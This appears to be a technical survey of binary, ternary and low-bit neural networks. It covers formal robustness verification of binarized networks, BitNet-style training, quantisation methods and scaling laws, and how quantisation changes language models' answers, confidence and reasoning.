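The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so a threshold of 0.4 has the same effect as a threshold of 1. If m of the inputs match the signs of their weights, the sum is 2m − 3, which is at least 1 when m is at least 2. The unit therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least two of these statements are true:

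- x₁ is +1.
- x₂ is −1.
- x₃ is +1.

Six conditions express this rule, two for each pair of statements. If the output is +1, at least one statement in the pair is true, and if the output is −1, at least one is false.

Now suppose the input is (+1, −1, +1), which makes all three statements true, and an attacker can change one input. To test the unit, one adds the conditions that at most one input differs from the original and that the output is −1. The output is −1 only if at least two statements are false, but changing one input makes only one false. The solver therefore proves that no solution exists, so the unit is robust to any single change. If the attacker can change two inputs, the solver finds an adversarial example such as (−1, +1, +1).

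Listing groups of statements like this is impossible for large units, because requiring at least 50 of 100 statements to be true would take about 10²⁹ conditions. Narodytska and colleagues instead add variables for running counts, such as "at least 3 of the first 10 statements are true". Each count can be worked out from the previous counts and one more statement, so about 5,000 extra variables are enough.

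Checking a whole network means combining the rules for all its units and requiring that each pixel stays within its limit and that the final answer is wrong. Any solution is an adversarial example. If no solution exists, the network is robust on that image.

### What solvers have proved

Narodytska and colleagues tested networks with four hidden layers, one of 200 units and three of 100. The formula for one image averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million conditions. They used 200 correctly classified images from each of three versions of MNIST, with a time limit of five minutes per image.

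For digits on photographic backgrounds, the guarantees disappear quickly as the limit grows. These results come from the faster method, which divides the network into two parts and rules out first-layer activations in groups.

| Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

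Jia and Rinard sped up these checks by changing both the solver and the networks. Their solver handles counting rules directly, without the extra variables, by keeping a tally for each unit and fixing the unit's output as soon as enough inputs are known. On a fully connected MNIST network, it was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

Binary networks are not automatically quick to verify, so Jia and Rinard also trained networks to be easy to check. One change was to set most weights to zero in every layer. A small convolutional network with ternary weights had a similar total number of zeros but few in its first layer, and checks took an average of 756 seconds. Spreading the zeros more evenly cut this to 0.002 seconds. For larger networks, they also added a penalty that keeps the number in each "at least" or "at most" rule small. On MNIST, this reduced the average time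 from more than 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

The next table compares their larger network, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with a real-valued network of the same architecture from earlier work. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change. Times are averages per image.

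| Data and largest pixel change | Binary: no attack | Binary: verified | Binary: time | Real-valued: no attack | Real-valued: verified | Real-valued: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 99.0% | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 97.5% | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s | 61.4% | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s | 42.8% | 19.8% | 422 s |

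The binary network's lead in the second row comes from the time limit. The solver ran out of time on 24% of the images for the large real-valued network, while a smaller real-valued network reached a verified accuracy of 80.7%. The binary network does lead narrowly in the last row, where the smaller real-valued network reached 20.3%, but a classifier that gets only 35% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right is of little practical use.

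Binary networks also have the advantage of exact arithmetic, because counting matches involves no rounding. Proofs for real-valued networks usually treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard cite their own earlier work, which exploited this mismatch to build adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

The more accurate binary networks mix binary layers with real-valued parts, which are hard to describe in a pure logic formula. Amir, Wu and colleagues therefore extended Marabou, an existing verifier for ordinary networks, to handle both in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). Solvers can also contain bugs, so some work, such as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), aims to produce answers that a separate program can check.

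### A proof holds for one precision

In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed that a network's robustness does not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits, so it isn't safe to verify a network at one precision and run it at another.

Even a single sign unit can behave this way. One example is a unit with input (1, 1) and weights (0.4, −0.3), which are then rounded to evenly spaced values. If each input can change by up to r, the weighted sum can fall by at most r times the total of the weights' absolute values. Dividing the weighted sum by that total gives the largest r that cannot flip the output.

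| Bits | Step size | Rounded weights | Sum | Largest safe change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5, −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375, −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.375, −0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.03125 | 0.40625, −0.3125 | 0.09375 | 0.13 |
| Full precision | – | 0.4, −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The unit withstands changes of 0.1 at 3, 4 and 6 bits, but not at 2 or 5. A proof for the 4-bit or full-precision version would not hold for the 5-bit one, so each version needs its own proof.

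Those proofs can be very hard to find. Verifying a binary network is already NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In 2021, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP. This result is about the worst case and applies when the number of bits has no fixed limit. With a small fixed number of bits, a proposed adversarial example can be checked quickly by running the network, so the problem stays in NP.

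### Flipped bits in stored weights

When faulty memory flips the bit that stores a binary weight, the unit's sum changes by only 2. In a unit with 4,096 random inputs, the flip has about a 1.2% chance of changing the output.

In a 32-bit floating-point number, the damage depends on which bit flips. Eight of the bits store an exponent, which sets the number's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, giving about 3.4 × 10³⁷. That weight then dominates the unit's sum. An 8-bit integer weight lies between these extremes, since its worst flip moves it by 128 steps, about half its range.

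If each stored bit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a million binary weights would contain about 100 wrong signs. A million 32-bit floating-point weights would contain about 3,200 wrong bits. About 100 of these would be the highest exponent bit of a weight, and one such error can be enough to ruin the output.

Binary networks still have a limit. If a share p of a wide layer's weights is wrong, the correlation between the correct and faulty sums is 1 − 2p. For random weights and inputs, the share of units that give the wrong output is then

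arccos(1 − 2p) / π.

In one layer, 0.6% of outputs are wrong when 1 weight in 10,000 is wrong, and 6.4% are wrong when 1 weight in 100 is wrong. In the second case, the next layer has faulty inputs as well as faulty weights, and about 17% of its outputs are wrong.

Trained networks can tolerate many wrong signs if they were trained with them. Galloway and colleagues drew one layer's weights at random, with probabilities set by the latent weights, which gives a rough measure of this tolerance. On ordinary MNIST images, the networks with random weights had error rates of 8%, 5% and 3% with 64, 128 and 256 filters in the first layer, compared with 1.2% to 1.3% for similar networks with fixed weights. Real memory faults could do more harm, because they can affect any layer and are as likely to reverse a weight with a large latent value as one close to zero.

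Some parts of a binary network stay in full precision, such as scale factors and often the first and last layers. A flipped exponent bit is just as dangerous there as in a full-precision network, so those parts need the most protection.

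## 2022 to 2026: language models with one to four bits per weight

An ordinary language model reads all its weights from memory to generate each token. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so using fewer bits per weight can make a model faster as well as smaller. That gave researchers a new reason to go below 8 bits. Most of them still train with latent weights and the straight-through estimator.

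### How BitNet trains

BitNet, a language model that Hongyu Wang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2023, has binary weights in its linear layers, which hold most of a language model's weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *pQuant*, use the same kind of layer. If W is a matrix of latent weights and x is a list of activations, the layer computes

y = (λ/γ) · sign(W − μ) · Q(x),

where μ is the mean of the latent weights and λ is the mean of their absolute values. Subtracting μ keeps the numbers of −1s and +1s roughly equal, and λ does the job of XNOR-Net's scale factor for the whole matrix. Q multiplies the activations by γ = 128/max|xᵢ| and rounds them to 8-bit integers.

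BitNet's successor, BitNet b1.58 (2024), uses ternary weights. Veldanda (2026), in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, writes the rounding rule as

q(W) = α · clip(round(W/α), −1, 1),

where α is the mean absolute latent weight. For the latent weights (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, −0.6), α is 0.45. Dividing by α gives (2, −0.44, 0.22, −1.33), which becomes (1, 0, 0, −1). Any latent weight smaller than α/2 in size turns into zero.

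If the activations are (2, 0.5, −1, 0.1), then γ is 64 and the integers are (127, 32, −64, 6), with the first one clipped from 128. The layer computes 127 − 6 = 121 without multiplication, then multiplies once by α/γ to get 0.85. The latent weights would have given 1.54. Such errors partly cancel in a layer with thousands of weights, but enough remain that the network needs to be trained with the rounding.

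Both versions of BitNet recompute the scale in every forward pass and send the gradient straight through the rounding to the latent weights, as BinaryConnect did in 2015.

### The 2-billion-parameter model

In April 2025 Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a ternary model with about 2 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2% in Microsoft's tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Among full-precision models of similar size, Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 55.2%, SmolLM2 1.7B 48.7% and Llama 3.2 1B 44.9%.

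A ternary model can therefore compete with others of its size. The comparison doesn't show how much the ternary weights reduce performance, because each developer used different training data and a different amount of it. TernaryLM isolated that reduction with a matched pair of models and found it was large, but the models were small and trained on little data.

The memory that ternary weights need depends on how the software packs them. A byte has 256 possible values, enough for five ternary weights (3⁵ = 243). Software usually handles weights in blocks of 128, which take 26 bytes, or 1.625 bits per weight. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) instead uses one bit per weight to mark whether it is zero, plus a sign bit for each nonzero weight. If a share z of the weights is zero, this takes an average of 2 − z bits per weight. In BitNet b1.58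 2B4T, 42% of the weights are zero, so the average is 1.58 bits. Across several ternary models and processors, the new layout made text generation up to 1.27 times faster, though it gave no speedup on one laptop-class chip.

### Weights that keep flipping

In low-bit training, weights often fail to settle on one value. *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022) found that many weights in image classifiers were still jumping between two neighbouring values at the end of training.

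Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.8, the allowed values are 0 and 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the rounded weight and 0.8. The gradient is −0.8 when the rounded weight is 0, and 0.2 when it is 1. With a learning rate of 0.05, a latent weight of 0.495 rounds to 0, so the next step raises it by 0.04 to 0.535. It now rounds to 1, so each step lowers it by 0.01, through 0.525, 0.515 and 0.505, until it returns to 0.495 and the cycle repeats.

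The rounded weight is 1 in four out of five steps, and the average loss is 0.08, four times what it would be if the weight stayed at 1. As in Ichikawa and colleagues' linear model, a smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the latent weight's swings without making the flips rarer.

In real networks the flips also disrupt batch normalisation, which collects means and variances during training for later use. Each flip changes the sums, so those statistics go out of date. Recomputing them after training raised the ImageNet accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, from 65.0% to 69.5% with 3-bit weights. ResNet-18's accuracy hardly changed, because its units add up many more weights, so each flip matters less.

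The final value of each flipping weight also depends partly on chance. When Nagel and colleagues searched for the better of each weight's two values, accuracy rose to 70.1%. Freezing weights that flipped too often during training gave 70.3%. Their other remedy, dampening, penalises the distance between each latent weight and its rounded value.

Language models normally recompute their normalisation statistics for every input, so weights that flip between quantised values have no stored statistics to corrupt. The flips still add noise to the gradients of all the other weights. Yang and Aamodt's *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) trained language models with 1- and 2-bit weights and activations, and found that latent weights piled up at the rounding thresholds with every optimiser used. It points out that freezing weights needs extra memory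 and a threshold that is hard to choose, and that strongly dampening the flips also blocks useful changes.

Their own method forces the latent weights into a bell-shaped distribution after every training step. It ranks the N weights in a matrix from smallest (0) to largest (N − 1), then replaces the weight of rank r with the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction (r + 0.5)/N of the area to its left. For example, (−0.9, −0.51, 0.49, 0.52) becomes (−1.15, −0.32, 0.32, 1.15). The method then rescales the weights to a fixed overall size. The weights stay in the same order but no longer crowd around a threshold. In models with up to 610 million weights, the method lowered perplexity by 2.5 on average and lengthened training by 4%.

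### Weights trapped at zero

Ternary rounding sets every latent weight between −α/2 and α/2 to zero. In *Tequila*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found many latent weights stuck at the edges of this range. They argue that a weight rounded to zero contributes nothing to the output and so receives only noisy, uninformative gradients.

That explanation is doubtful because the gradient of a zeroed weight does carry information. It estimates how the loss would change if the weight were no longer zero. Oscillation also produces a pile-up at the threshold when a weight's best value lies between 0 and α.

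Their remedy gives the zeroed weights a second job. If Z is the set of weights that round to zero, each output becomes

y = (the usual ternary sum) + λ · Σ wᵢ, with the sum over Z,

where λ is a small factor. The gradient for a zeroed weight changes from xᵢ · ∂L/∂y to (xᵢ + λ) · ∂L/∂y, so part of it no longer depends on the input. After training, the added sum is one fixed number per output and costs almost nothing to use. One number per output is also all that the zeroed weights contribute.

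The table gives average accuracy on six tests for Llama 3.2 models after 10 billion tokens of low-bit training.

| Model | Full precision | BitNet's ternary rule | Tequila |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 50.2% | 44.5% | 47.1% |
| 3 billion weights | 58.0% | 51.0% | 53.0% |

Huang and colleagues say that Tequila comes within 1% of full precision on ARC, two sets of science questions. This is true only of the smaller model. The two models' average gaps over all six tests are 3.1 and 5.0 points.

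The counts of zeros in finished models fit the trapping idea but don't prove it. If the latent weights followed a bell curve, BitNet's rule would set 31% of them to zero. In BitNet b1.58 2B4T, 42% of the weights are zero, and the share ranges from 30% to 51% in the 29 ternary models that Georganas and colleagues examined. But some of those models use other rounding rules, and many of a model's weights may be unnecessary.

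### A few very large activations

Rounding activations is difficult in language models because a few activations are far larger than the rest. BitNet sets the step size in proportion to the largest activation. If that activation is 100, the 8-bit steps are 0.78 wide, and every activation below 0.39 in magnitude becomes zero. At 4 bits the steps would be about 16 times as wide.

*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that learn where to clip activations, or learn the step size and an offset. Clipping makes the steps finer but distorts large values, which may matter a great deal.

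Rotation avoids this trade-off. If R is a matrix that preserves lengths, so that RᵀR = I, then Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx). A network can therefore rotate its activations and undo the rotation in the weights without changing the result. A suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value. With 4,096 activations, a rotation could reduce a single large value 64-fold. The rotation takes some computation unless the designers can merge it into a neighbouring layer.

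### Three attempts to improve on the straight-through rule

Three methods from 2026 address the mismatch between the rounded forward pass and the unrounded backward pass, but only one replaces the straight-through rule.

**JacQuant**, by Yi, Vivekraja and colleagues (2026), in *JacQuant*, multiplies the gradient by a learned number b for each group of weights, typically 128 of them. To estimate b, it adds small random changes δᵢ to the latent weights and measures the resulting changes Δqᵢ in the rounded ones:

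b = Σ δᵢ · Δqᵢ / Σ δᵢ²,

limited to between 0 and 1 and averaged over time. For weights well inside the grid's range, the rounded values move by about as much as the latent ones on average, so b is close to 1 and the rule is the ordinary straight-through estimator. If many weights in the group lie beyond the end of the grid, their rounded values don't respond, and b falls.

With ternary weights and 16-bit activations, JacQuant lowered the perplexity of a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights from 14.8 to 13.9, compared with 9.6 in full precision. The rest of the training recipe mattered more. At 2 bits, adding JacQuant to the ParetoQ recipe lowered perplexity from 13.5 to 12.3, but a newer recipe called WinQ reached 11.9 with the plain straight-through rule. Adding JacQuant to WinQ lowered it only to 11.8.

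It is also unclear why the method should help with Adam. Adam rescales each step, which should cancel most of the effect of a multiplier that changes only every 50 to 200 steps. The convergence theory assumes plain gradient steps.

**Q-MINO** (Li, 2026) keeps the straight-through gradients but combines several recent ones. It uses the weighted average with the smallest length, so that opposing components cancel out. For example, it would combine (1, 2) and (1, −2) into (1, 0), which removes the back-and-forth in the second weight. A penalty limits the use of gradients computed when the rounded weights were very different from the current ones, and the result must point roughly along the latest gradient.

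In tests on CIFAR-10, Adam with the plain rule was more accurate than Q-MINO at every precision, with 83.8% against 76.6% at 8 bits and 76.1% against 74.6% at 2. Q-MINO lost less accuracy between 8 bits and 2 (2.1 points against 7.7), but mostly because its result at 8 bits was poor. It also has to store several past gradients and sets of rounded weights, which would take a lot of memory for a language model.

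**QUASAR**, by Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, leaves the backward pass alone and improves the rounded weights. It starts from an approximation for how much rounding raises the loss near a minimum:

L(r) − L(w) ≈ ½ · Σ hᵢ (rᵢ − wᵢ)²,

where w are the latent weights, r the rounded ones, and hᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of weight i. QUASAR estimates hᵢ from the average squared gradient, which Adam already stores. At each training step it tries 15 clipping ranges for every group of weights, fits the best step size and offset for each range, and keeps the one with the smallest estimated damage.

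If a group has the weights ±0.1, ±0.4 and ±1.5, and 2 bits per weight, standard training spreads the four levels from −1.5 to 1.5, so the four small weights share only two levels. If the loss is also 100 times less sensitive to the two large weights, a narrower range works better. Once the weights are assigned to levels, the best step size gives a weighted error of 0.101 for the full range and 0.026 for a range three-tenths as wide. The narrower range clips the large weights but separates the small ones, and QUASAR would choose it.

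The next table compares the three methods with ordinary straight-through training at 2 bits. The gains are in percentage points of accuracy on each paper's own tests.

| Method | Backward pass | Largest model tested at 2 bits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JacQuant | Learned multiplier per group | Language model, 8 billion weights | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Q-MINO | Straight-through, several gradients combined | Small image classifier | −1.5 |
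| QUASAR | Straight-through, unchanged | Language model, 8 billion weights | 10.9 to 14.3 |

QUASAR's large gains are partly due to a weak baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B, it beat ordinary training by 13.4 points but BitDistiller, a 2024 method, by only 2.2. QUASAR adds 1.4% to training time. Its success suggests that at 2 bits, the choice of allowed values limits accuracy at least as much as the made-up derivative does.

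### How loss depends on bits, size and data

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, fits formulas to 465 training runs. In full precision, the loss of a model with N weights and D training tokens is roughly

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where the other letters are fitted constants. Training with P-bit weights has the same effect as having fewer weights. It replaces N with

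N · (1 − e^(−P/c)).

Rounding to P bits after training instead adds a separate penalty,

C · (Dᵈ/Nᵉ) · e^(−P/f).

Rounding a trained model's weights increases its loss, and this increase grows with the amount of training data. More data lowers the loss before rounding, but beyond some point the increase from rounding outweighs that gain, and further training makes the rounded model worse. Tests on briefly trained models can therefore underestimate the harm from rounding.

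QUASAR's approximation suggests a reason. The size of the rounding errors depends mainly on the grid and the spread of the weights, but errors of the same size raise the loss more if longer training leaves the loss more sharply curved around the final weights. A model that has fitted more data may depend more on the exact values of its weights.

Published results disagree on several points. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), by Xu Ouyang and colleagues, also found that rounding does more harm after longer training, but in its formula the harm falls as a power of the number of bits rather than exponentially. Two such curves can agree within the range tested and still give different predictions outside it.

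Studies also disagree about how the penalty for training at low precision from the start changes as training gets longer. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, the penalty doesn't depend on the amount of data. Veldanda describes a 2026 study by Thomassen which found that the penalty for 6-bit training grows. In Veldanda's own experiments with tiny ternary transformers, the penalty shrank, and for one design it fell from 21% of the loss to 5%. These studies differ in precision, model size and training length, so both trends could be real.

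Researchers also disagree about whether low-bit models catch up with full-precision ones as they get larger. The BitNet b1.58 paper reported that ternary models match full-precision ones from about 3 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues found that binary models gain much less from added size than full-precision models do. They think this is because a few weights in an ordinary model matter far more than the rest, whereas all the weights in a binary BitNet matter about equally. They therefore keep about 5% of the weights at 8 bits. Their model with 700 million weights matched a BitNet with 1.3 billion when both were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

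### How the baseline decides the verdict

Atome-LM, a tiny ternary language model with about 60,000 weights, shows how much such results can depend on the comparison. It has three pathways and a router that mixes them for each token. Its developers reported 22% lower perplexity than a same-sized full-precision transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and attributed the difference to Atome-LM's design.

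In September 2026, Veldanda repeated the comparison under one training recipe, in 98 runs with transformers of several shapes. The models predicted children's stories one byte at a time. The table gives the average loss on unseen text, where the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave the correct next byte.

| Model | Precision | Loss after 16 million bytes | Loss after 130 million bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
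| Transformer, 1 layer of width 52 | Full | 2.835 | 2.195 |
| Transformer, 3 layers of width 32 | Full | 3.239 | 2.143 |
| Transformer, 6 layers of width 24 | Full | 3.477 | – |
| Atome-LM design | Full | 2.808 | 1.668 |
| Atome-LM design | Ternary | 3.290 | 1.993 |
| Simple recurrent network | Full | 2.704 | 1.516 |
| Simple recurrent network | Ternary | 3.376 | 1.942 |

After training on 16 million bytes, the ternary model's loss is 5% lower than the six-layer transformer's and 16% higher than the one-layer transformer's. All the transformers have almost the same number of weights, so someone who tested only one shape could have reported that the ternary model was better or that it was worse. The best shape also changes with the amount of training. After 130 million bytes, the one-layer transformer is the worst of the three that Veldanda tested.

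With the longer training, the ternary model beats every full-precision transformer in the comparison. The router isn't needed for this gain, since a simple recurrent network without one does about as well in ternary form and better in full precision.

Ternary weights raised the loss by 5% to 9% in the transformers after 130 million bytes of training, by 19.5% in the Atome-LM design and by 28% in the recurrent network. The architectures may not be the cause of these differences, because the transformers kept 14% to 22% of their weights in full precision and the other two kept only about 2%.

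The learning rate could also reverse a conclusion. Liu and colleagues found in ParetoQ that it is better to spend about 90% of training in full precision and the rest at low precision. In Veldanda's experiments, this schedule beat training in ternary throughout only when the low-precision stage used a learning rate about ten times the peak rate of the full-precision stage. With the lower rate usual for fine-tuning, the schedule looked 15.3% worse.

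### Training at low precision or rounding afterwards

Rounding a trained model's weights takes far less computation than training it again. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, converted a language model with 4 billion weights to ternary weights using only 64 text samples of 2,048 tokens each. They rotated the weights, rounded them to three values per group, and gave the most sensitive weights, about 3.5% of the total, a second set of ternary values to correct the remaining error. For the rounding they used GPTQ, which works through each matrix column by column and adjusts the columns not yet rounded to compensate for the errors so far.

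Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 64.5% to 54.7%. Accuracy fell much less on questions about a given passage (84.7% to 81.4%) than on a broad test of knowledge (68.5% to 51.0%). Perplexity rose by 37% on text from the same source as the 64 samples and by 46% on general web text.

The model's file shrank only from 8.29 to 3.96 GiB. The ternary values need about 0.7 GiB. The token embeddings and the output layer, which stayed at 16 bits, take up another 1.4 GiB, and scales and other data account for the rest. Malik and colleagues found no speed advantage. In a test on one matrix size, their ternary routine was 4.6 times slower than the standard 16-bit one.

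Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ternix*, trained a ternary model instead. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, and used the straight-through estimator to train the ternary version to reproduce the original's output probabilities on about 655 million tokens. They made every learned weight in the text model ternary, including the embeddings. The table compares the ternary model with the original, a version of the original rounded to 4 bits, and a smaller model at 4 bits. Speeds are from the same laptop.

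| Model | Weight file | Average on seven tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 16-bit | 19.31 GB | 65.3% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rounded to about 4 bits | 6.17 GB | 64.7% | 9.8 |
| Ternix-9B, ternary | 2.53 GB | 50.2% | 32.2 |
| MiniCPM5-2B, rounded to about 4 bits | 1.56 GB | 48.7% | 27.8 |

Rounding to 4 bits barely lowered the score, while ternary weights lowered it by 15 points even after training. The smaller model, with about 2 billion weights, scored nearly as well as the ternary one and had a smaller file. When memory is limited, a large ternary model is therefore worth comparing with a small 4-bit one, as well as with the model it came from.

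The two ternary projects used different models and tests, so their scores don't show whether training works better than rounding. Counathe and colleagues compare the two methods directly on one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In full precision, it averages 68.4% on their reasoning, coding and long-text tests.

| Method | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 1.5% | 13.0% | 62.0% |
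| Rounding with GPTQ | 1.8% | 54.1% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary low-bit training | 20.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| QUASAR | 34.8% | 59.5% | 66.1% |

At 4 bits, GPTQ did slightly better than ordinary low-bit training, and QUASAR added only 0.4 points. At 2 bits, the model stopped working after rounding, and even the best training recovered only half of its original score. Yi and colleagues found a similar failure in Llama 3 with ternary weights, where GPTQ gave a perplexity of about 46,000 and low-bit training gave 14.8. Malik and colleagues' result shows that more elaborate rounding can avoid such a failure, at least on simpler tests.

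### Four bits in practice

Several developers now release open-weight models trained with 4-bit weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (August 2025) store most of their weights in a 4-bit floating-point format, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) uses 4-bit integers for its largest layers. Both companies introduced the 4-bit weights after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Google has published versions of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 trained with 4-bit weights, alongside the full-precision versions.

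Counathe and colleagues tested Google's 4-bit version of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that averages 38.1% on their tests in full precision. In one integer format, simple rounding scored 31.9%, Google's trained version 34.0% and QUASAR 35.8%. In another common 4-bit format, Google's version and QUASAR both scored 35.6%, so training gained very little over rounding that took account of each weight's importance, which scored 35.2%.

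Low-bit training can matter more when activations also have 4 bits. In NVFP4, a format from the chip maker NVIDIA, each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale, so each value takes 4.5 bits on average. With both weights and activations in this format, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 60.9% to 39.4% after rounding with GPTQ, but only to 52.6% after ordinary low-bit training and 55.7% with QUASAR. The rounded model often failed to finish long answers. But on the older Qwen3-8B, GPTQ scored 37.5% and ordinary training 36.6%, so the benefit of training depends on the model.

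Most low-bit training saves nothing during training, because it only simulates the rounding and does the arithmetic at 16 bits or more. Pre-training in real 4-bit arithmetic is harder, since the gradients must be rounded too. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA reported training a model with 12 billion weights this way on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, the same as a version trained at 8 bits. NVIDIA used rotations to spread out large values and stochastic rounding for the gradients. It kept some layers and the latent weights, which accumulate the updates, at higher precision.

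## 2023 to 2026: does a quantised language model behave like the original?

A quantised language model can keep the original's average accuracy and still answer many questions differently. Suppose the original gets 80 of 100 questions right. After quantisation, 5 of its right answers become wrong and 5 of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 10% of the answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes flips. Its flip rate leaves out wrong answers that change to other wrong answers. Including them would make the rate 1.2 to 1.4 times as high on multiple-choice tests.

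A quantised model can have the same accuracy as the original but get different questions right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) points out that if both models have accuracy a, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to a. At 60% accuracy, the range is 20% to 60%.

### How many answers change

Dutta and colleagues applied six quantisation methods to chat models from the Llama-2 and Yi families and ran the models on seven tests. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but flip rates reached 13.6%. Only the method with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips.

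Quantisation flipped more answers on harder tests. One 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of large models flipped 12% to 30%.

The two kinds of flip nearly balance because wrong answers change more often than right ones, which makes up for the changes that land on another wrong option. Wrong answers change more often because the model gives them a smaller lead in probability over the next option. In Llama-2 70B, this lead averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, 3 of them become wrong. About 5 of the 40 wrong answers change, and if half of those land on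 the right option, 2 or 3 become right.

*Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) shows that quantisation also changes single tokens. 4-bit chat models choose different tokens from the originals where the top two choices are almost tied, and one different token can change the rest of the reply. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of top choices that changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' next-token probabilities. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means that about 5% of the top choices change. With 2-bit weights, 94% to 100% of the top choices changed.

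Quantisation can change a model's answers without making them worse. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that 8-bit copies of three small chat models assigned almost the same probabilities to reference text as the originals. Yet at most 35% of the copies' replies to a set of harmful requests matched the originals' word for word, and the verdict on whether the model had complied changed for 3% to 10% of the requests. These changes went in both directions and left the overall compliance rate about the same.

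Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are also associated with worse free-form answers. GPT-4 gave the replies of the 16-bit Llama-2 70B 7.43 out of 10, and those of its 4-bit versions between 6.80 and 7.02. But one 4-bit version of the 13B model scored 6.81, above the original's 6.52. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the grading, which could also explain part of the losses.

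### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit rounding with GPTQ lowered models' confidence in the right answer. The drop varied in size between models and occurred mostly on questions where the original model was already unsure.

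That does not necessarily mean worse calibration, because an overconfident model that became less sure of everything could end up better calibrated. But anyone who has tuned a confidence threshold on the original, for instance to decide when to pass a question to a human, should check it again on the quantised copy.

### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which gives rounding errors more chances to build up. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Accuracy hardly changed with 8-bit weights and activations, and it usually fell by about one percentage point when only the weights were quantised, to 4 bits. They rate 3-bit weights as risky, meaning a loss of 3 points or more. The models lost up to four times as much accuracy on hard competition problems as on school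 maths.

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, studied how quantised models' reasoning goes wrong. The table gives their results for a model with 1.5 billion weights on 500 maths problems. AWQ is a rounding method that protects the weights with the largest effect on the output. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. The last column counts errors in which the model found the right answer while reasoning but didn't give it as its final answer.

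| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens | Found the answer, then lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 85.6% | 5,200 | 19 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 | 39 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 | 64 |
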